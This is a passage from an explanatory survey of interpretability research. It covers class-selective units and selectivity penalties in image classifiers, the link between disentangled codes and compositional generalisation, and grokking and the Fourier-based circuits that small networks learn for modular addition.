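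InceptionV1 has a unit that responds only to cars, but the next layer spreads this information over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this lets the network use fewer units, since cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can usually distinguish them.

Even some of the curve detectors were not single units. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed that the units left gaps in the range of orientations they covered, and that units responding to curves in two orientations helped to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same layers, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features from a long learned list. The paper found additional curve detectors in the gaps. They were not apparent from any single unit, and some units that had seemed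 uninterpretable helped to represent interpretable features. Someone who had inspected only single units might have predicted that the network would handle curves at those angles poorly, although it represented them along other directions in activation space.

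## Training networks to have more or fewer selective units

Removing a unit from a trained network cannot show whether the network would have learned the task just as well without it. Even if the removal has little effect, the network may have needed units like it while it was learning. Testing whether networks need to learn selective units therefore requires changing the training itself. Leavitt and Morcos did this by including a measure of selectivity in the loss that training minimises.

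### Adding selectivity to the loss

That quantity is the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Leavitt and Morcos give it a second term:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

In the first term, which is standard for classifiers, $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The second term contains the mean class selectivity index,

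$$\mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $U_l$ the number of units in layer $l$. Averaging within each layer first stops the late layers, which have more units, from dominating the result. The output layer does not count, because its units have to be class-selective.

Since training lowers the loss, a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. With $\alpha = -1$, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and reducing it to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13. With $\alpha = 0$, selectivity has no effect on the loss and the network trains as usual.

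For each value of $\alpha$, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table compares penalised networks with ordinary ones:

| Network | Data | Mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | none detectable |
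| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG16 variant | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 variant | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.03 | about −1 |

ResNet18's best accuracy was 53.60 per cent, compared with 51.57 per cent without the penalty. Its accuracy dropped increasingly far below this baseline only when its mean selectivity fell below about 0.10.

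A network with a low mean selectivity index can still have a few highly selective units. With a mean of 0.22, one unit in ten could have an index of 0.9 if the rest averaged 0.14, so the improved ResNet18 may have kept some selective units that it needed. The ResNet20 had a mean of about 0.01, so at most about one unit in 80 could have an index of 0.9, if we weight all layers equally. It still lost only about 2 points, which is good evidence that a classifier can learn this task with almost no class-selective units.

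The gain in ResNet18 is harder to interpret. Selective units may harm a network, as Morcos and colleagues suspected, or the extra penalty may have improved accuracy on new images by making it harder to fit the training images too closely. The other two networks did not improve.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest $\alpha$ tested, 0.1. At $\alpha = 5$, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but this large drop is less informative than the small one at $\alpha = 0.1$. Guessing among 200 classes gives a loss of $\ln 200$, or about 5.3, and at $\alpha = 5$ raising the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 1 would lower the loss by 3.25. Training can therefore reduce the loss a great deal even if accuracy falls. At $\alpha = 0.1$, raising selectivity could lower the loss by at most 0.065, yet accuracy still fell.

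Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the reward for selectivity lowered accuracy simply by switching units off. In ResNet20 it left many "dead" units, which output zero for every image and can no longer learn. When they replaced ReLU with a function that lets such units recover, the dead units disappeared but accuracy hardly improved. At $\alpha = 0.7$, where ResNet20 had lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its units were still active for over 80 per cent of images.

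Applying the penalty to only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Applying it to only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Class selectivity therefore seems to be least useful in early layers. The penalty acts only on selectivity for classes, so these experiments don't show whether a network could do without curve detectors.

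### Whether the selectivity moved elsewhere

A network could also satisfy the penalty by rotating its representation, so that no single unit is selective but later layers can still distinguish the classes using linear combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

One test compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of units in one network that match combinations in another. Rotating either network's activations does not change the distance it gives. If the penalty only rotated the activations, a penalised network should be about as far from an ordinary network as from another penalised network with different starting weights. It was further from the ordinary network at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet18. So the penalty did more than rotate the activations, although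 the distance alone does not show whether the difference was a loss of selectivity.

For the other check, they searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest mean selectivity, using one set of images to find the directions and another to measure their selectivity. The stronger the penalty, the less selectivity they found, which suggests that the penalty had removed selectivity and not just shifted it from single units to combinations of units.

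In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search found about the same amount of selectivity whatever the penalty. This makes sense, because the output layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so the classes have to be separable along some directions by then. Near the output, the penalty may mostly have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos call the result of their search an upper bound, but a search by small steps can miss the best directions, so some layers may contain more selectivity than it found.

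A network can also lower a unit's index by adding a constant to all its activations. A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 on beds and 0.1 elsewhere has an index of 0.8. Adding 9.5 raises the means to 10.4 and 9.6 and lowers the index to 0.04, although the unit still separates beds from other things just as well and the next layer can subtract the constant. Two of their measurements suggest that the networks did more than add constants. The search for selective directions subtracts each direction's lowest activation before calculating the index, which removes any such constant. The penalty also lowered the units' precision, which a constant would not affect because precision depends only on which images activate a unit most.

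### Damaged and manipulated images

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested such networks on altered images. One test used Tiny ImageNet photographs with 15 types of natural corruption, such as blur, at several levels of severity. Ordinary ResNet18 networks classified 13.5 per cent of these correctly on average, and networks trained to be less selective ($\alpha = -2$) classified 17 per cent correctly. Lower selectivity helped with all 15 types. The less selective networks were also better on uncorrupted photographs, but the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for that.

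Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. As the attacks grew stronger, networks with higher selectivity kept more of their accuracy. Selectivity made no difference on a third set of images, which were unaltered photographs that people had chosen because they fool classifiers. We therefore cannot predict from a network's mean selectivity whether it will do better or worse on out-of-distribution images unless we also know what kind of images they are.

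Leavitt and Morcos offer an explanation for the difference between corruptions and attacks. In less selective networks, a small change to the image changed the output more, and a given unit was about equally easy to disturb on every image. An attacker can exploit this by choosing the change. A corruption such as blur is not chosen to fool the network, so most of its effect may fall on directions that have little influence on the answer.

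They also trained networks to be robust and measured how selectivity changed. AugMix, which trains on altered and mixed copies of images, lowered selectivity about as much as a weak penalty with $\alpha$ between −0.1 and −0.2. Training on adversarial images raised it. They conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other, though these methods change many things in a network besides its robustness. Changing the training images did affect the units, but lower selectivity doesn't show that a network was trained with AugMix, since a penalty also lowers it when the images are unchanged.

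### Selective units during training

If networks can do without class-selective units, why does ordinary training produce them? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the answer by measuring selectivity throughout training instead of only at the end. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network made up of four successive blocks of layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training set).

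Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks during the first epoch, and had already risen by about a fifth of the way through it. In the first three blocks it fell over the next few epochs and settled at about 0.2 to 0.4, while in the last block it stayed at about 0.7.

They also removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third blocks, this did more damage in the early epochs than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. The trend was less clear in the second block. But in all three blocks, removing units in random order did even more damage, including in the early epochs. The last block was the only one where removing the selective units did more damage than removing units at random.

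Ranadive and colleagues also used the selectivity penalty, applying it to the first three blocks with $\alpha = -20$ and varying when it began. Networks penalised from the start (epoch 0) did much worse than ordinary ones, but those penalised from any of epochs 1 to 5 onwards did almost as well as ordinary networks, so only the first epoch seemed to matter. Rewarding selectivity during the early epochs did not help.

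The early selective units may not be necessary. The penalty was very strong. At $\alpha = -20$, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of only about 6.9. At $\alpha = -1$, penalising selectivity from the start made little difference. Any penalty this large might disrupt an untrained network, and penalising some other property just as strongly would help to test this. Networks also recovered when the researchers switched the penalty off after four epochs, reaching the accuracy of ordinary networks by about epoch 20. With the penalty left on, they had still not recovered after 60 epochs. A network can therefore miss the early surge and still reach normal accuracy if it is free to develop selective units afterwards.

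Penalising selectivity from the start lowered accuracy on both the training images and new ones. The early selective units may therefore help the network learn the task at all, rather than specifically help it generalise to new images. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that a network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer, so early layers can learn crude class detectors and pass their signals straight to the output. In support, they found that early and late layers represented images much more similarly in the first epochs than later. They leave open how the early selective units help.

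If most selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from the first epochs, someone who studies only the finished network may think they are part of how it now classifies images, when they are mostly a remnant. Or ablation may show that the units hardly matter, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that they never did. The clearest case is the networks penalised from epoch 5, which ended up with very little selectivity in these layers and generalised almost as well as ordinary networks. Their final units would not reveal that they had first gone through a selective phase.

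### One unit for each factor

A unit can also be easy to describe because it responds to only one property of the input, such as an object's horizontal position. Researchers call a code disentangled if each factor that varies in the data has its own unit. Such a code ought to help a network generalise to new combinations of factors. For example, if one unit represents shape and another represents position, a network that has seen squares on the left and ellipses on the right has already learned both values it needs to represent a square on the right.

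Some early results fitted this. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that a model trained on handwritten digits with particular combinations removed, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, could still reconstruct the missing ones. But as Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, nobody had checked whether a model with a less disentangled code would have done as well.

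Montero and colleagues made that comparison using variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. Some versions include an extra pressure towards disentangled codes. The researchers scored each code by how closely each of its units followed a single factor. One of their data sets, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They left out three different amounts of it:

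| Missing from training | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all five factors | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and rotations | Models rebuilt the missing images |
| Every image that combines two particular values | Squares on the right | Models failed |
| Every image with one particular value | Anything on the right | Models failed |

Models passed the same tests regardless of how disentangled their codes were. In the easiest test, the missing ellipses closely resemble others the model has seen, so it can succeed by similarity alone. The hardest test isn't really about combinations, because the model has never seen anything on the right. The middle test is the important one, and the models failed it. Those with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

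None of the trained models had a perfectly disentangled code, and those under the strongest pressure to disentangle reconstructed even the training images less well. Montero and colleagues therefore trained a model that received the true value of each factor and only had to draw the image. It scored better overall but still did not draw the missing combination, a square on the right. Every input unit in this model has a complete and correct description, but someone who knew all the descriptions would have wrongly expected the model to draw that square.

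*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives the argument for the other side. If two feature values never appear together in the data but each appears separately, then

$$p(X=x) > 0,\qquad p(Y=y) > 0,\qquad p(X=x,\,Y=y) = 0$$

and a model that extracts each feature separately meets only familiar values. The argument is sound for a later stage that also treats the features separately, such as one classifier that names the shape and another that names the position. Drawing a square on the right requires both at once, and the layers that combine them have never been trained on that pair.

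Evidence from other kinds of network is mixed. Montero and colleagues cite a 2016 study of short-term memory by Bowers and colleagues, in which a network could recall lists containing new words only if it had developed highly selective units for letters. They also cite a 2020 study of language by Chaabouni and colleagues, in which networks with mixed codes handled new combinations as well as networks with disentangled codes, as long as the training data were varied enough.

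*Lost in Latent Space* (2022) later considered whether the models failed because they did not divide images into their parts. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested a model that does, including on pill shapes in new colours and hearts at new rotations. These tests differ because a new colour leaves a shape's outline unchanged, while a rotation changes the outline in a way that depends on the shape. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes interacting factors like shape and rotation as the case where models with well-separated factors still fail, and says that the relationship between disentangled codes and new combinations "remains unclear".

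In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) traced one such failure through the layers of a network. Their networks received a horizontal position $x$ and a vertical position $y$ on separate units and had to draw a single bright spot there. The training set included every value of $x$ and every value of $y$, but no spot in the central region of the image. When given a position in the centre, the networks drew several spots, because they combined memorised training images that shared the given $x$ with others that shared the given $y$.

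To see where the separation broke down, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activations changed when $x$ or $y$ changed slightly. Their score for a layer is

$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}$$

where $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are the squared sizes of the changes caused by $x$ and by $y$, and $g_{xy}$ measures how far the two changes point in the same direction. If they are perpendicular, the score is 1, and if they are identical, it is 0.5. The score fell from layer to layer, so the later layers were mixing what the input had kept apart.

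The researchers prevented the failure by making the network represent $x$ and $y$ separately in the image itself, either by changing its design or by using specially chosen training data. The second method leaves the information carried by the input units unchanged, so descriptions of those units are the same for a network that can draw a spot in the centre and for one that cannot.

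## A network that learned modular addition

Researchers have come closest to reading a network's rule from its units in small networks that learned modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of $p$, one adds two numbers between 0 and $p-1$ and takes the remainder after dividing by $p$, so if $p$ is 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. Liu and Lu used this task, and earlier findings about it made their filtering possible.

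The task is unusually easy to study because it has only $p^2$ possible inputs. A researcher can record a unit's activation on all of them, which nobody can do for photographs.

### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was given as a separate symbol that didn't indicate its size or order, so a network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. In their best-known example, a network was trained on half of the division table. It answered nearly all of these equations correctly within 1,000 training steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly rose before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

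The delay depends on the amount of training data. On a task about rearranging five objects, when networks saw between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point less data increased the time they needed to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. When they saw more of the table, accuracy on the training and held-out parts tended to rise together. On the formula $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, networks only memorised, even when they saw 95 per cent of the table. So when a network reaches perfect training accuracy, its accuracy so far does not show whether it will soon generalise or never will.

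### Adding on a circle

One rule for modular addition is to place the numbers at equal distances around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/p$. Adding the angles of $a$ and $b$ gives the angle of $a+b$, and because a full turn returns to the start, this gives the remainder without any division. The angle of $a$ can also be $2\pi ka/p$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to $p$.

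To score a possible answer $c$, one turns back by the angle of $c$ and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. Adding the results for several frequencies gives

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. If $p$ is prime and $k$ lies between 1 and $p-1$, this happens only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which makes $c$ the right answer. Every term in the sum is then at its maximum, so no other answer can score as high. For $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$, the scores are:

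| Answer $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour, 3, scores 0.62. With two, the scores are 2 and 0.40. The gap widens because answers that are close together on one circle are further apart on the other.

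The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. If $p$ is 113, then for any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. For $k=14$, that wrong answer is off by 8. The same answer scores −0.99 for $k=35$, and if the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

A network can compute these scores using identities from school trigonometry. Writing $w$ for $2\pi k/p$,

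$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

The first two lines multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. The third line is only a weighted sum, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants for each answer $c$ and the output weights can store them.

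### What the neurons showed

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this rule in a trained network. The network was a small transformer, the design behind most language models, with 512 neurons in its one main layer. It learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113 and was tested on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs, but its test accuracy took about 10,000 epochs to reach nearly 100 per cent.

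When they plotted a neuron's activation for every pair, they saw a regular wave that repeated as $a$ or $b$ increased. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 per cent), a formula with a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the variation in activation. The whole network relied on five frequencies, the ones in the example above. "A wave of frequency 42" is therefore a good description of a unit in this network.

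A list of the inputs that most activate such a unit would have been little help in finding that description. At frequency 42, the numbers nearest to 0 on the circle are 35 and 78, followed by 70 and 43. A neuron that peaks at 0 would be most active for pairs of these numbers, which look unrelated to anyone who doesn't already know about the circle.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used the waves. They replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values the formulas predicted, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. This is a more demanding test than removing a unit, because it keeps only the part of the unit's activity that the description captures. They also identified ten directions across the neurons, two for each frequency, which carry $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$. Keeping only the activity along these directions halved the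 loss. Removing that activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

### Why one neuron is not enough

No single neuron in this network can determine the answer. A neuron has a fixed output weight for each possible answer, and it adds its activation times that weight to the answer's score. ReLU activations are never negative, so when a neuron is active, it contributes most to the answer with the largest weight, whatever the two input numbers are. The inputs can change the size of that contribution, but they can't make the same neuron contribute most to 2 for one pair and to 3 for another.

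*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), explains what the population contributes. They trained a simpler network with 512 neurons on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights followed a cosine wave with a single frequency and a phase $\varphi$, which sets where the wave peaks. Its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase.

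The reason for the doubled phase is easiest to see if neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, as He and colleagues assume in much of their theory. If the wave has height 1, the neuron's activation is $(\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi))^2$ and its output weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$. Multiplying the two gives its contribution to the score of $c$:

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos w(a+b-c) + \cos\big(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi\big) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi)\Big]$$

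The first term in the brackets is the score the rule needs, and the other two are noise. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, with $k=1$ and $\varphi=0$, the brackets come to −0.35 for the right answer and 1.55 for the answer 0, so this neuron on its own would give the wrong answer. Only the noise depends on the phase, so if three neurons have phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, their noise terms cancel exactly while their useful terms add up. ReLU produces more kinds of noise, so cancelling it takes more neurons. In the trained network, the phases of the neurons that shared a frequency were spread almost evenly round the circle.

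These neurons would also look unimportant on the class selectivity index. If each possible sum counts as a class, a squaring neuron's mean activation for the sum $s$ is $1+\cos(ws+2\varphi)$. This is about 2 for the sum that activates the neuron most and averages about 1 over the others, so the index is only about 0.34, even though a short formula describes the neuron exactly.

The random starting weights decide which frequency a neuron ends up with, as He and colleagues also show. Each neuron starts with several frequencies, and the one that is strongest and best aligned at the start outgrows the rest. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different starting weights. All four generalised, each using three or four frequencies, which mostly differed from network to network. Neurons in different networks can therefore be described in the same way, as waves with one frequency,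 but the description of a particular neuron does not carry over to another network.

### The rule forms before test accuracy rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they looked for it earlier in the same training run using two measures. The restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five important frequencies in its output scores. The excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Without them, the network should still do well if it has memorised the pairs, but badly if it relies on the rule.

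| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the rule, but this change is not visible in its accuracy or loss on complete inputs. Test loss drops only when weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, has removed much of the memorised solution that was interfering with the rule.

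This is good evidence that an internal analysis can reveal a coming change in generalisation that accuracy does not. But the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes is typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could avoid part of this problem by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest. That would still require knowing that the rule consists of frequencies. They also say that their measures give no threshold for predicting when test accuracy will rise.

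The type of regularisation mattered too. Networks also generalised late when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with moderate dropout, though these networks used more frequencies. No network did so with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the rule requires it to be spread over many.

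### Clock and Pizza

Finding waves in a network's neurons does not show how the network combines those waves. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. Both represented the numbers as points on circles and answered every pair correctly. One was an ordinary transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied, while the other had attention weights that were the same for every input. Constant attention weights matter because a network can otherwise use attention to multiply quantities that depend on $a$ and $b$, as the first two trigonometric identities require.

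Zhong and colleagues call the procedure based on those identities the Clock. It adds the two angles and scores each answer by $\cos w(a+b-c)$. The network with constant attention used another procedure, the Pizza. It begins by averaging the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it:

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\times\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

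All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The lines divide the disc into slices, and the network has to find out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in. It can do this without multiplying, because absolute values are easy to build from ReLU and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. This doubles the angle from $w(a+b)/2$ to $w(a+b)$ and leads to the score

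$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Four pairs whose answer is 2 modulo 7 show its effect on the score of the right answer:

| Pair | Clock, any $k$ | Pizza, $k=1$ | Pizza, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

With only $k=1$, the Pizza barely separates the right answer for 6 + 3 from its neighbours, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is near the centre. The second frequency makes up for this. With an even modulus, the Pizza can fail completely because pairs with different sums can share a midpoint, as 1 and 7 do with 2 and 8 on a 12-hour clock face.

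Zhong and colleagues used two tests to tell the procedures apart. One measures whether moving the point for $a$ slightly changes an answer's score in the same way as moving the point for $b$. The Pizza uses only the average of the two points, so both movements have the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the result was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the ordinary one.

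The other test, distance irrelevance, uses the network's score for the right answer to each pair. It divides the average spread of that score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$ by its spread among all pairs. If the difference determines the score, as in the Pizza, the result is near 0. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. When the researchers kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

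A researcher who knew only that the units in both networks followed waves could not have told the two procedures apart. Test accuracy would not have helped, since both networks reached 100 per cent. Disrupting the networks reveals the difference. With only its three main circles, the Pizza network got 91.4 per cent of pairs right, while the Clock network still got all of them right.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks, varying how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks with nearly constant attention mostly used the Pizza procedure, those with nearly normal attention mostly used the Clock, and the change between the two was sharp. But the two procedures did not cover all the networks. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met the strict criterion for placing the numbers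 on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements largely unexplained.

### Whether there are two procedures

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two networks work differently. They grouped all neurons that shared a frequency, rather than describing neurons one at a time, and studied the shape that each group's inputs formed across all pairs of numbers. In both of Zhong and colleagues' networks, the shape was a flat disc, with two directions explaining over 99 per cent of the variation. The Pizza produces this shape by averaging. They conclude that both networks use the same procedure and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not occur in practice.

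Their evidence comes from the first layer of neurons, before ReLU, while Zhong and colleagues measured how the final scores behave, so both sets of measurements can be right. The shared disc makes it doubtful that the ordinary transformer adds angles by multiplying in its attention layer, but it doesn't explain why one network's scores depend so much more on $a-b$.

A network can also score high on distance irrelevance without using attention to multiply. Suppose the neurons square their input again, but each has separate phases for $a$ and $b$, spread independently round the circle. The noise cancels as before, and so does the factor that depends on $a-b$, so the network gets exactly the Clock's score. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a shape consistent with independent phases in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*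 (2026), networks that learned addition modulo 31 under several learning rules all scored between 0.976 and 0.990. These scores are firmly on the Clock's side of the test, but they don't by themselves show that the networks carry out the Clock's steps.

### How many examples the rule needs

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels left open why training finds a general rule when the same network could memorise. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose an answer for networks with weight decay. They compare two parts of the network, called circuits, one that memorises answers and one that applies the rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. Training rewards large scores for right answers while weight decay penalises large weights, so over time the network should come to rely on the more efficient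 circuit.

As in Morcos and colleagues' argument about storage, memorising needs more weight as examples are added, but the rule does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs 1 unit of weight per example and the rule needs 1,000 units in total. The rule then needs less weight than memorising once there are more than 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical data-set size. Grokking occurs above it if the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, so that it memorises first and then switches to the rule.

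"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested its assumption about weight size on addition modulo 113. As the data set grew, networks that could only memorise, because their labels were random, needed larger weights to produce the same output scores, while networks that used the rule for addition did not.

The theory also led to a prediction that nobody had tested. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, it should lose its ability to generalise, because memorising those examples takes smaller weights than applying the rule. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the whole table and then on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the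 size at which this happened, as the theory predicts. The smaller data sets contained no new or incorrect examples, so having too few examples was enough to make the networks lose a correct rule.

Varma and colleagues expected that the two circuits might both influence a network's output near the critical training-set size, and found that this sometimes happened. At least 6 of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs ended with intermediate test accuracy. The critical size depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that had already learned the rule still got about 70 per cent of test pairs right when trained further on only 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000. Varma and colleagues call the concept of a critical size oversimplified.

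Changing the amount of training data has a visible effect inside these networks. Varma and colleagues split the output scores into a part that fits the sum of cosines and a remainder, which they attribute to memorising. As the number of examples grew, the ratio of the first part to the second rose steadily, over six orders of magnitude. But this split requires knowing the rule beforehand, and the remainder is only what the rule leaves unexplained, since they do not know how the network memorises. They predicted the loss of generalisation by comparing how efficiently the network could generalise or memorise. Descriptions of the neurons before the further training could not have predicted it, because they would have been the same whether the next data set was large or small.

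The explanation is also incomplete. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example, and the network still generalised, though very late. Varma and colleagues suggest that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits.

### Beyond small mathematical tasks

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the modular-addition network as moving from rote memorisation to principled understanding, but the principle covers a narrow range of inputs. Every number in the test pairs also appears in training pairs, so the network only has to handle new combinations of familiar symbols. It has no symbol for a 114th number and no way to receive a different modulus. The analysis therefore explains generalisation to new samples of the same kind, but nobody could use this network to test whether the analysis also predicts behaviour on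 out-of-distribution inputs.

Delayed generalisation also occurs elsewhere. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tasks. According to Varma and colleagues, *Omnigrok* produced the delay by starting training with very large weights. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression, which has no hidden units. A long delay followed by a sudden rise in test accuracy therefore does not by itself show that units have been forming a circuit.

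The waves occur in fewer tasks than the delay does. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, but notes that the version with ordinary waves is specific to modular addition. Even in a closely related task, a wave can be hard to recognise. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is the same task as adding modulo $p-1$ with the symbols renamed. For $p=7$, the renaming puts the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, in which each is three times the one before, modulo 7. A neuron whose activation forms a smooth wave in this order would look irregular to a researcher who plotted it from 1 to 6.

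*Assign and Add* (2026) found the same structure in a network that learned a larger task with modular addition as one step. Over all pairs of numbers, the inputs to one of the network's neurons matched the predicted wave of frequency 11 almost perfectly. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar waves in large language models that do arithmetic. These results suggest that the waves also occur in networks that do more than modular addition, although both concern arithmetic, where researchers knew what to look for.

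Nobody has such a formula for most of what large networks do. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network with a single circuit. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in larger networks too, but their account of the sudden switch depends on two distinct groups of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in how fast they develop and how much weight they need.

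## Toy networks and a game agent trained on less varied data

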